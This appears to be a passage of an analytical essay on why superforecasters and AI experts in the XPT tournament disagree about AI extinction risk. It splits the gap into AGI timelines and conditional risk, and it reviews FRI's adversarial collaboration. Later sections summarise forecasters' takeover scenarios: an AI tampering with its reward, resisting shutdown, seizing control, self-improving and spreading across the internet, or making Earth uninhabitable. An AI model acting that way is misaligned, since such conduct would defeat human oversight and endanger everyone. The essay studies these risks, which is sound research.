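| Superforecasters' conditional risk is 1.5% and AI experts' chance of AGI is 25% | 32% | 68% |

Small errors in the medians could move the 19% figure to anywhere from under 10% to about a third, but arrival would still be the smaller component. Using a different definition of advanced AI could change the result more, because the groups were much further apart on the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), at 3.8% and 15%.

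### What individual answers could add

Forecasts also vary widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Half of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13% or less, while about a quarter put it at 50% or more. Those two sets of superforecasters disagree about AGI's arrival far more than the median superforecaster and the median AI expert do.

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) converted 163 individual forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, from superforecasters and experts together, into yearly risks. Among the nonzero answers, the forecast at the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the one at the 5th. The choice between a median and various kinds of average could change the combined estimate by a factor of 22, more than the ninefold difference between the two groups' medians.

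Seven people, six of them superforecasters, put the chance of AI extinction at exactly zero. Grilo supposes they meant an extremely small number, since nobody can be completely sure that humanity will survive. But a zero would contradict a person's other answers if they gave AGI a real chance of arriving by 2070 and put the risk of AI extinction above zero if it did.

Grilo's analysis covers only the forecasts that assume nothing about AGI, and no one seems to have published a similar analysis of the survey's conditional answers. Pairing each of the 78 superforecasters with each of the 21 AI experts who made both sets of forecasts would give 1,638 separate splits, which could differ greatly. For example, a superforecaster might share the group's median conditional risk of 1% but give AGI only a 2% chance of arriving by 2070. Compared with an expert who holds the median views, a 20% chance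 of AGI and a 6% conditional risk, arrival would account for 56% of the logarithmic gap. If the superforecaster instead gave AGI a 60% chance, the arrival component would be negative, because this superforecaster thinks AGI is more likely than the expert does but still gives a lower extinction risk.

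## How much does the split depend on the wording of the questions?

The 19% figure for arrival depends on how FRI defined AGI in the postmortem survey. In the same survey, FRI also asked about transformative AI (TAI), which it defined as world GDP in some year being more than 15% above that of any earlier year. Growth at 15% a year would double the world economy every five years. The definition doesn't mention AI, though it is hard to think of much else that could cause such growth.

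### Replacing AGI with transformative AI

The table below compares the survey's medians for TAI and AGI. (Hadshar sometimes rounds the superforecasters' 3.75% to 3.8%.) The shares in the last two rows come from applying the logarithmic method to the medians.

| | AGI by 2070 | TAI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival, superforecasters | 13% | 3.75% |
| Chance of arrival, AI experts | 20% | 15% |
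| Extinction by 2100 if it arrives, superforecasters | 1% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2100 if it arrives, AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Arrival component | 19% | 56% |
| Conditional component | 81% | 44% |

With TAI in place of AGI, the arrival component triples and becomes larger than the conditional-risk component. The Shapley method gives almost the same result, 55% for arrival and 45% for conditional risk. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 15% forecast for TAI and changed nothing else, they would close 27% of the gap between the two groups' products, compared with 7% if they adopted the experts' forecast for AGI.

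The groups differ by a factor of 4 instead of 1.5 on whether TAI will arrive, and by a factor of 3 instead of 6 on how dangerous it would be. The second factor is smaller because the experts halved their estimate of the conditional risk while the superforecasters kept theirs at 1%. If only the arrival estimates had changed, arrival would account for 44% of the gap on extinction risk.

The experts thought extinction less likely after TAI than after AGI, possibly because TAI requires a year of 15% growth, which in turn requires a working economy and people alive to report the figures. If AGI killed everyone before such a year, the future would count as one with AGI but without TAI. The medians fit this explanation. If TAI never arrives without AGI, the experts' medians imply a 5% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 without TAI, and a 15% risk of extinction in those futures, five times the risk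 with TAI. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 1%. But the 15% comes from subtracting medians based on only 23 people, so it could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem with the 56% figure is that it covers little of the risk. For superforecasters, 3.75% × 1% is about 0.04%, a sixth of their overall estimate of 0.225%. For experts, 15% × 3% is 0.45%, a little over a fifth of their 2%. The equivalent products for AGI covered about three-fifths of each group's estimate. So the 56% figure divides less than a quarter of the gap between the groups, and the rest of the gap comes from futures where TAI has not arrived by 2070.

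The medians imply that extinction risk in futures without TAI by 2070 is about 0.19% for superforecasters and 1.8% for experts. When the Shapley method includes this risk as a third component, TAI's arrival accounts for 6% of the full gap, risk given TAI for 11%, and risk without TAI for 83%. The experts apparently think a future without TAI by 2070 is more than half as dangerous as one with it. A year of 15% economic growth is therefore a poor test of whether the AI they fear has arrived. The AGI split deserves more weight for this reason, although the TAI split shows that a different definition can change whether arrival or conditional risk is the larger component.

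### The same growth forecast in three settings

The TAI estimates are also unstable. In both the tournament and the survey, FRI asked for the chance that, in some year by 2100, world GDP would exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. This is the definition of TAI with a deadline 30 years later, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a lower probability than TAI by 2070.

Both groups' median forecasts were lower for 2100 than for 2070, even though the later date allows more time. The 23 AI experts in the survey gave a median of 15% for transformative AI (TAI) by 2070 and 5% for the same growth by 2100. The 78 superforecasters gave medians of 3.75% and 3%. Some people must have contradicted themselves, because if everyone's forecast for 2100 had been at least as high as their forecast for 2070, the median would have been too.

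Forecasters may have started from the world economy's historical growth of a few percent in a typical year when asked about economic growth, and from recent progress in AI when asked about "transformative AI". If so, the "transformative AI" label raised the experts' estimates far more than the superforecasters'.

The next table shows what each version does to the logarithmic split if the conditional risks stay at 1% and 3%.

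| Forecast of 15% growth | Superforecasters | AI experts | Arrival component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, as "TAI", by 2070 | 3.75% | 15% | 56% |
| Survey, as GDP growth, by 2100 | 3% | 5% | 32% |
| Tournament, as GDP growth, by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% | 67% |

The conditional risks assume TAI by 2070, so the forecasts for 2100 don't match them exactly, but the rows still show that the 56% isn't at all firm. Much of the instability comes from the experts' figures. The tournament figure of 25% comes from only five AI experts, and the median was a fifth as high among the 23 who answered in the survey. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% among 34 people to 3% among 78.

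### Nick Bostrom and the four tests

During the tournament, FRI had asked about the arrival of advanced AI in two other ways. One question concerned when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The other asked for the year in which a single, publicly known AI system would be able to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine
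- answer questions competently across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind employers set in job interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

Participants expected both of these well before the survey's AGI, as Hadshar reports.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
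| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Median year for the four-test system | 2060 | 2046 |

FRI didn't ask forecasters how likely Nick Bostrom was to say by 2070 that AGI exists, but it did ask about 2050 and 2100. A straight line between the median answers for those years gives about 42% for superforecasters and 62% for AI experts by 2070. Those figures are roughly three times the 13% and 20% that the two groups gave for AGI by 2070 in the survey.

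Part of the difference must come from the definitions. Bostrom might affirm that AGI exists after seeing an expensive laboratory prototype, long before AI met the survey's definition by cheaply replacing nurses and builders or transforming the world as profoundly. A system could pass the four tests without affecting the economy at all, which may be why the superforecasters expected such a system soonest. They gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, while the same straight line gives only a 31% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed AGI by then.

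But definitions could explain the whole difference only if, in about two-thirds of the futures where Bostrom has affirmed AGI by 2070, the world still has no cheap substitute for human labour and no comparable transformation. Someone could believe this if they expect factories, laws and habits to change slowly, especially if Bostrom's affirmation came in the 2060s, but not if they expect AGI to spread quickly.

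Small samples could also contribute. Of the 32 AI experts in the tournament, only five answered the Bostrom question and nine answered the four-test question. The median of five people is just the third-highest answer, and the growth question shows how far five experts can be from a larger group. Small samples are a weaker explanation for the superforecasters, since about 30 of them answered the Bostrom question. Counting only those who also took the survey barely changes their medians, which are then 21% by 2050 and 74.9% by 2100. The growth question shows no sign that the superforecasters who chose to answer were more optimistic about AI than the others in the survey.

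The way FRI asked may matter too. Hadshar observes that participants gave longer timelines when asked directly about AGI or TAI than when asked indirectly. People asked for the year in which a system will pass four tests may assume that one eventually will, while people asked for the chance of AGI by 2070 may be more likely to consider that it may never come. The setting also changed, from a tournament with teammates and prizes to a survey that people answered alone. During the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' answers about Bostrom fell by 42%. The AI experts' standard deviation tripled, although one person changing their mind could do that in a group of five.

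The logarithmic split depends on the ratio between the groups' arrival estimates, not on how high they are. The ratios of 62% to 42% and of 20% to 13% are both about 1.5. If the groups differed sixfold on how dangerous Bostrom's AGI would be, as they do for the survey's AGI, arrival would account for 18% of the gap instead of 19%.

To fit the overall forecasts, the risks conditional on Bostrom's AGI would have to be lower. A 42% chance of AGI and a 1% risk if it arrives would give the superforecasters an overall risk of at least 0.42%, nearly twice the 0.225% that the survey respondents gave in the tournament. To match 0.225%, their conditional risk could be no more than about 0.5%. The limit for the experts is about 3.2%. So either the forecasters thought of Bostrom's AGI as a less dangerous technology, or they did not connect their answers about timelines with their answers about extinction.

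### Changing the deadline

The Bostrom question has one advantage over the survey: it uses the same deadlines as the tournament's extinction question. If AI short of AGI poses no risk of extinction, and Bostrom would recognise AGI promptly, the remainder risk is zero and the conditional component is the part of the gap that arrival doesn't explain.

| Deadline | Ratio of extinction forecasts | Ratio of Bostrom forecasts | Arrival component |
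|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 9 | 41% |
| 2050 | 37 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 2100 | 8 | 1.2 | 7% |

The groups disagree substantially about whether AGI will have arrived by 2030. Both think it probably will have by 2100, so arrival can explain very little of the gap in extinction risk by that date. As the deadline moves back, the ratio between their extinction forecasts falls from 200 to 8. On a logarithmic scale, the shrinking disagreement on the Bostrom question accounts for about three-fifths of that fall. The rest must have another source, such as superforecasters' willingness to give extremely small numbers for the near future.

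The percentages are imprecise because they rest on only five experts, and the 2030 row also depends on the superforecasters' 0.0001% forecast for extinction. The 2100 row is less fragile, because even if the experts had been certain that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, arrival would have accounted for only 14% of the gap. The share of the gap explained by arrival therefore depends on the date, and it is smaller for this century as a whole than for the next few years.

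### Timelines from two models

FRI also used the tournament's forecasts to calculate timelines that participants had not given directly. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, published in 2020, estimates how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. It then forecasts when someone could afford that much computation, based on hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms.

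The Direct Approach model, which the research group Epoch released in 2023, also forecasts when developers could afford enough computation. It uses scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI systems improve with more training computation, to estimate how much they would need.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar replaced the figures for prices, spending and algorithms in Cotra's model with the superforecasters' median forecasts. The model then gave a 35% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar did the same with Epoch's model for both superforecasters and experts. These experts include specialists in other risks because too few AI experts had answered the relevant questions.

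| Model and source of inputs | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, superforecasters | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters | 38% | 53% | 66% |
| Direct Approach, all experts | 49% | 65% | 74% |

One sentence in the Direct Approach post gives 35% and 46% by 2070 instead of 53% and 65%. Those figures can't be right for this model, because they are lower than its results for 2050, and a later deadline can't make an event less likely. The 35% matches the biological anchors result, so Hadshar probably copied it from the post about that model by mistake. When Hadshar included only people who had answered the survey, the results were 54% and 64%, which also supports the higher pair.

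The superforecasters' estimate for TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, so the models' results were 9 to 14 times as high. The definitions differ, since neither model requires the economy to grow by 15% in a year. More importantly, Hadshar thinks participants would have rejected the models' assumptions, judging by their comments during the tournament. A person can expect computing to become cheap and still doubt that it will be enough to produce transformative AI. However, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's emphasis on computation has held up, because the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from building giant data centres.

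The ratio between the groups' probabilities is more useful here than the probabilities themselves. Using each group's own inputs, the Direct Approach model produces a probability of TAI by 2070 that is only 1.2 times higher for the experts than for the superforecasters. When FRI asked the groups directly, the median for all experts was 16%, more than four times the superforecasters' 3.75%.

This suggests that the disagreement about TAI was not mainly about spending or the pace of algorithmic progress. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%, both far below the 34% to 91% that Epoch derived from historical trends. The groups probably disagreed more about whether enough computation would produce transformative AI and how quickly it would change the economy. The models can't measure that disagreement because they apply the same assumptions to both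 groups. The factor of 1.2 therefore leaves out part of the groups' disagreement about arrival, and doesn't show that arrival hardly matters.

### Extinction from AI or from any cause

Every split based on the survey is also uncertain because the survey's question didn't specify a cause of extinction. The wording Hadshar quotes is "the probability of human extinction" if AGI had arisen by 2070, whereas the tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI. Hadshar labels the survey answers as AI extinction risk, but someone who read the question literally would also have counted nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

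This matters because the survey medians of 1% and 6% are the same as the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 from any cause, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Taken literally, the answers suggest that neither group thought AGI would make extinction any more likely. The superforecasters' increase from 0.225% to 1% would then come entirely from comparing extinction caused by AI with extinction from any cause.

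On this reading, the arrival component falls to zero. If superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% both overall and when AGI arrives, they must also put it at 1% when AGI doesn't arrive. The same is true of the experts' 6%. Agreeing on the chance of AGI would therefore do nothing to close the five-point gap. The Shapley method would attribute about 17% of the gap to futures with AGI by 2070 and 83% to futures without it, because both groups think futures without it are much more likely.

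The match between the medians is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they come from different people. The 6% for extinction from any cause includes forecasts from experts on nuclear war, pandemics and climate, while the 6% after AGI comes from 23 AI experts. The people who took the survey had also given lower forecasts of AI extinction than their groups as a whole. If their forecasts for any cause were lower too, their estimates did rise when they were asked to assume AGI. The superforecasters' median was 1% for any cause, after AGI and after TAI, but 1% is a natural answer for people who think something is unlikely and don't have a precise number in mind.

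The superforecasters' 1% for extinction from any cause isn't a solid baseline either. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, biological threats and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half as much. Medians needn't add up exactly, and the superforecasters may have allowed for dangers that FRI hadn't listed. But the numbers are too loosely connected to be good evidence that the superforecasters thought AGI would add nothing to the risk.

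Most participants probably took the question to be about extinction caused by AI, even though its literal wording covered any cause. They had spent months on a tournament that asked specifically about extinction from AI, and they had just been told to imagine that AGI had arrived, so it would have been strange to include causes such as an asteroid. The literal reading also makes their views hard to understand. Both groups had given AI a substantial share of the total extinction risk, so they should have expected extinction to be more likely if AGI arrived by 2070. Someone could believe that AGI would prevent as many disasters as it caused, for example by stopping pandemics, but this belief is unlikely to have been common enough to determine the median in both groups.

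The reply is persuasive, but some participants may have answered literally, in which case the medians mix two questions. On either reading, the groups' estimates of AI extinction risk if AGI arrives can't exceed 1% and 6%, because extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. (The tournament also counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, but few disasters would leave only a few thousand survivors without killing everyone.) If AGI doesn't make extinction from AI less likely, these estimates must be at least as high as the overall ones, 0.225% and 2%.

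Within those limits, the experts' conditional risk could be anywhere from 2 to 27 times the superforecasters'. The arrival component of the AGI split would then be between 12% and 38%, so confusion about the cause couldn't make arrival the larger component. For TAI, where the experts' conditional risk was at most 3%, the same check puts the arrival component between 35% and 67%, so either component could be the larger one.

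## What do the groups still disagree about once advanced AI is assumed?

In the AGI split, the groups' different arrival forecasts account for about a fifth of the gap in extinction risk by 2100. The rest comes from disagreement about how soon AI would do serious harm in a world with AGI, and whether anyone would survive. XPT forecasts give a rough idea of how much each disagreement matters, and the teams' written arguments suggest some of the reasons.

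### How soon harm would follow

In the postmortem survey, FRI asked about extinction by 2200 as well as by 2100. Hadshar gives these medians:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

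With an extra century, the superforecasters' estimate for AGI rises from 1% to 3%, and the experts' rises from 6% to 7%. The ratio between them falls from 6 to 2.3, which removes about half of the gap on a log scale. The later deadline also removes about half of the log-scale gap for TAI. The change is much smaller in percentage points, with the AGI gap narrowing from 5 points to 4 and the TAI gap staying at 2.

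A deadline can make people seem to disagree about how dangerous AGI is when they really disagree about how quickly it would do harm. Suppose two forecasters both think AGI will arrive in 2060 and have a 10% chance of eventually wiping out humanity. If one expects extinction to take 20 years and the other 100, their estimates of extinction by 2100 will be 10% and 0%, but both will estimate 10% by 2200.

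The survey medians suggest a milder version of this. Superforecasters place about a third of their risk up to 2200 before 2100, while experts place six-sevenths of theirs there. For the century after 2100, superforecasters add 2 percentage points to their estimate and experts add 1. The typical expert apparently thinks that if humanity survives AGI until 2100, most of the danger will have passed, while the typical superforecaster expects a small risk to persist. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found a similar contrast over the next 1,000 years among a different set of forecasters.

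The contrast is weaker for TAI, where both groups add 2 points after 2100. The share of the logarithmic gap that the later deadline removes also depends on rounding. It would be 39% if the superforecasters' 1% for AGI were really 1.5%, and 66% if it were 0.5%. Some of the superforecasters' increase could also come from dangers other than AI, since the survey question didn't name a cause of extinction.

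The groups may also have imagined AGI arriving at different times, because "by 2070" includes both 2035 and 2069. For the four-test AI system, Hadshar reports arrival dates of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts. If those dates also applied to AGI and the yearly risk stayed constant after it arrived, 29% of the superforecasters' risk up to 2200 would fall before 2100, close to the third in their actual forecasts. The experts' share would be 35%, far below the six-sevenths in theirs. So an earlier arrival date can't explain the experts' answers unless they also expect the danger to be greatest in the first few decades after AGI arrives.

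FRI didn't ask for the overall risk of AI extinction by 2200, so the full split can't be repeated for that date. Multiplying each group's chance of AGI by its conditional risk gives 0.39% for superforecasters and 1.4% for experts, and disagreement about arrival accounts for about a third of the logarithmic gap between these products. But these products leave out futures in which AGI arrives after 2070, when it could still have more than a century to cause extinction. Superforecasters consider those futures 87% likely. If they put the risk by 2200 in those futures at just 1%, this would add 0.87 percentage points, more than twice the 0.39% above.

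The closest substitute is a tournament question about the year in which humans will go extinct from any cause. Williams, in a summary of the XPT's questions about humanity's future, reports that the superforecasters' 90% interval starts in 2250 and the experts' in 2080. This implies that each group saw about a 5% chance of extinction by the year its interval starts. The answers are consistent with superforecasters spreading risk over a longer period, but they can't replace the missing AI forecasts because they cover all causes of extinction.

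### From catastrophe to extinction

Another way to break down the disagreement is by how many people die. In the tournament, superforecasters' median forecasts were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for AI extinction by then, while AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median implies that superforecasters expect about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction and experts expect 25%, though ratios of medians are only approximate.

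These two percentages differ by a factor of 1.4, while the catastrophe forecasts differ by a factor of 5.6. On a logarithmic scale, the step from catastrophe to extinction accounts for only 16% of the gap, and the rest is disagreement about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

The same calculation gives a different result for earlier deadlines:

| Deadline | Catastrophes ending in extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophes ending in extinction, AI experts | Share of the extinction gap from this step |
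|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 6% | 33% |
| 2050 | 4% | 22% | 47% |
| 2100 | 18% | 25% | 16% |

Superforecasters seem to think that an AI capable of killing hundreds of millions of people by 2050 would be very unlikely to kill everyone by then. Their forecasts for 2100 are much closer to the experts'. This fits their slower timetable, although the figures for 2030 and 2050 depend on very small extinction forecasts.

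Superforecasters and experts disagreed less about whether an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether a nuclear one would. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and nuclear extinction at 0.074%, while the 13 nuclear experts gave 8% and 0.55%. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gap between the extinction forecasts comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. FRI suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone, which left less room for disagreement.

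The catastrophe forecasts don't assume that AGI arrives, so they also reflect the disagreement about arrival. If arrival accounts for about 19% of the extinction gap, as in the AGI split, then nearly two-thirds of the gap comes from disagreement about whether AGI, once it arrives, would lead to catastrophe. The two-thirds figure is rough because the AGI split uses a smaller sample. This part of the gap also overlaps with the disagreement about timing, since people who expect harm to come slowly will give a lower chance of catastrophe by 2100.

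### Could AI kill everyone?

Each XPT team wrote a rationale with its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. In the extracts Hadshar quotes, one team said the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people was perhaps the most common argument against extinction from AI. Another pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the outside world. A third argued that an AI at war with humanity would have little more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons.

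Forecasters on the other side replied that an AI wouldn't need to find people if it made the planet uninhabitable. They imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, or one that cooled the Earth to help its computers run. They also thought AI might invent weapons that nobody has yet considered.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, later examined the question in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team concluded that nuclear war probably couldn't kill everyone. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might be deadlier, but an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. However, a few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet too hot for humans. Vermeer's analysis supports the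 superforecasters' view that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but also the reply that remoteness wouldn't always protect people.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control without killing most people. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after a bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's nine million people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction slowly and by any method. This weakens the argument that scattered populations would make extinction difficult, but it doesn't show that extinction would happen by 2100. A takeover this century followed by extinction in the next would count towards the survey's risk by 2200 but not by 2100.

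XPT forecasters also disagreed about whether people could defend themselves against advanced AI. One team expected the United States, Russia, China and other military powers to attack an AI that tried to seize mines, chip supplies and robot factories. Another noted that AI might improve defences as well as weapons, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines. Others replied that people might react too slowly, and that a single careless developer could create a dangerous system. These arguments concern conditional risk, since they matter only if someone has built a sufficiently powerful AI.

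### Would AI have a reason to?

Some forecasters doubted that an AI would want to harm people. They thought it might find humans useful and prefer to control them, or turn to space, where resources are far more plentiful. Others answered that an AI could be dangerous without wanting to harm anyone. If it was trained to maximise a reward, it might tamper with the source of the reward and then stop people from switching it off. It might also use up resources that humans need, or fight other AIs and kill people in the process.

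Later writers have developed both sides. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would destroy its own supply chain, including engineers whose knowledge of chipmaking isn't written down. The AI could learn to do this work itself, but it would need to test its abilities before risking its survival on them. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the AI would have a reason to act sooner, because the people who built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. So even forecasters who agree that an AI would want humans gone could disagree about how long it would wait.

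The teams also debated whether developers could prevent misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The more optimistic forecasters noted that safety research was growing and might produce breakthroughs, and that some AIs could keep others in check. One team thought forecasters tend to underestimate defences when they have no historical record.

The pessimists thought safety research was falling behind. Their evidence included another forecasting tournament, whose participants had underestimated progress on most AI tests but overestimated it on the only one somewhat related to safety. They also worried that companies would put profit first, and that developers might get only a few chances to correct a powerful system. Like the dispute about motives, this disagreement is about how risky advanced AI would be if it arrived. It may also help explain the experts' timetable,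 because if the danger depends on whether developers get the first powerful systems right, much of it would come soon after AGI arrives.

### Would people hand over control?

Several forecasters thought people would keep AI away from anything that could cause a catastrophe. One argued that nuclear war involves unavoidable delays, so letting an AI make the decisions faster would add risk for no benefit. Others expected people to hand control to AI because it would be efficient and convenient. They noted that armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack.

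Whether this argument concerns arrival or conditional risk depends on the definition of advanced AI. AGI as the survey defines it could arrive as a cheap substitute for human labour before people trusted it with power grids or weapons, so their caution would mainly lower the conditional risk. The 15% growth that defines TAI would be hard to achieve without handing a lot of work to AI, so if people refused to do that, TAI might never arrive.

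Regulation might delay advanced AI, reduce the risk once it arrives, or both, under either definition. One forecaster suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws that discouraged risky research and steered the work in safer directions. The pessimists on one team didn't think effective regulation was possible. Some forecasters also feared that people would dismiss the danger because it sounds strange, or be too busy with more immediate threats such as cancer and car accidents.

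In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the groups disagreed more about regulation and risk than about what AI would be able to do. On capabilities, for example, AI experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. But he also saw their large disagreement about 15% economic growth as a clue to why their risk estimates differed, since it may reflect different views of how quickly and freely people would put AI to use.

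### Breakthroughs and self-improvement

Some arguments were mainly about whether AGI would arrive soon. Forecasters who doubted it would thought researchers needed new breakthroughs, not just more data and computing power, and pointed to earlier predictions that had proved too optimistic. Those who expected it sooner pointed to language and image models that had surprised experts in the previous few years.

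Self-improvement affects both the arrival of advanced AI and the risk once it exists. Some forecasters thought that an AI of roughly human ability could redesign itself, find more efficient algorithms and spread to computers connected to the internet. This could bring advanced AI sooner, make it harder to control and shorten the delay between its arrival and harm.

Hadshar lists no argument specifically against the idea that advanced AI would emerge suddenly. The closest replies came from forecasters who expected progress to require breakthroughs, or who thought that criminals, protesters and hostile states would attack AI systems. Attackers could corrupt an AI's training data or sabotage its data centers. Attacks that slowed AI development would lower the chance of AGI by 2070, and if they also worked against a finished system, they would lower the conditional risk too.

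### How much did each argument matter?

The rationales don't show how much each argument influenced the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that some participants contributed to them more than others, that people may have had reasons they never wrote down, and that the arguments don't represent a consensus even within a team. Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that research assistants had to condense millions of words, so the published summaries also reflect the researchers' understanding of the debate.

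The quoted passages also usually contrast people with higher and lower forecasts, or pessimists and optimists, rather than experts and superforecasters. So an argument could have lowered the forecasts of both experts and superforecasters by the same proportion, without changing the ratio between them.

Counting how often people mentioned an argument would be a misleading way to judge how much of the gap it explains. One team thought the argument about scattered populations was perhaps the most common one against extinction. But it mainly concerns whether a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that step accounts for only about a sixth of the gap for 2100. The superforecasters' medians still imply that nearly one in five AI catastrophes would end in extinction.

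## Did structured debate trace the disagreement to timelines?

In April and May 2023, FRI paid 22 people from opposite ends of the dispute to work out together why they disagreed. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues used it to test whether the two sides disagreed about AI in the next few years, AI in the longer run, or something more basic than AI.

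All 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

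The groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, a wider category than extinction in the XPT. It also includes a collapse that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. One sceptic estimated that an economy that small would mean the death of at least 85% of humanity.

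### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics began by reading the case for AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

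The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' forecasts still did not overlap at the end, when the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

Even the small changes in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher.

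Each side could list most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. It is also not unusual for opponents to keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published FRI's study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

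### Both groups expected powerful AI

FRI also asked whether "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, defining it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. For the answer to be yes, more than 60% of a panel of leading US economists would have to agree that AI had reached this level. The median forecast was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants.

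This is the most direct test of the arrival component, because the forecasts for powerful AI and for catastrophe have the same deadline. If only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the remainder risk is zero, and dividing each group's final risk estimate by its chance of powerful AI gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Arrival explains none of the gap. Its share is slightly negative (−0.4% on the logarithmic method and −1% on the Shapley method) because the sceptics were a little more confident that powerful AI would arrive.

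The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving, which limits how much disagreement over arrival can explain, whatever the size of the gap. If the concerned group had been certain of powerful AI, arrival would still have explained only 2% of their logarithmic gap with the sceptics. That share is small partly because FRI chose these people for their extreme disagreement, and the gap between them was 167-fold. With the same two arrival forecasts, arrival would have explained 5% of the XPT's eightfold gap.

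The definition deserves more suspicion. In the XPT's postmortem survey, the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Powerful AI has 30 more years to arrive than AGI did in that survey, and it only has to beat people at cognitive work, not replace all human labour cheaply. Some sceptics stressed this difference. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still need people, much as self-driving cars could handle most driving long before they could handle all of it. They also expected AI to take longer to master physical work than mental work.

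The sceptics gave a median 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, perhaps because it cost too much or governments held it back. The concerned group's median was 4%. Subtracting these medians leaves roughly a 70% chance of widely deployed powerful AI for the sceptics and 84% for the concerned group. If only widely deployed AI could cause the catastrophe, this difference would explain about 4% of the gap between the groups' risk forecasts on a logarithmic scale.

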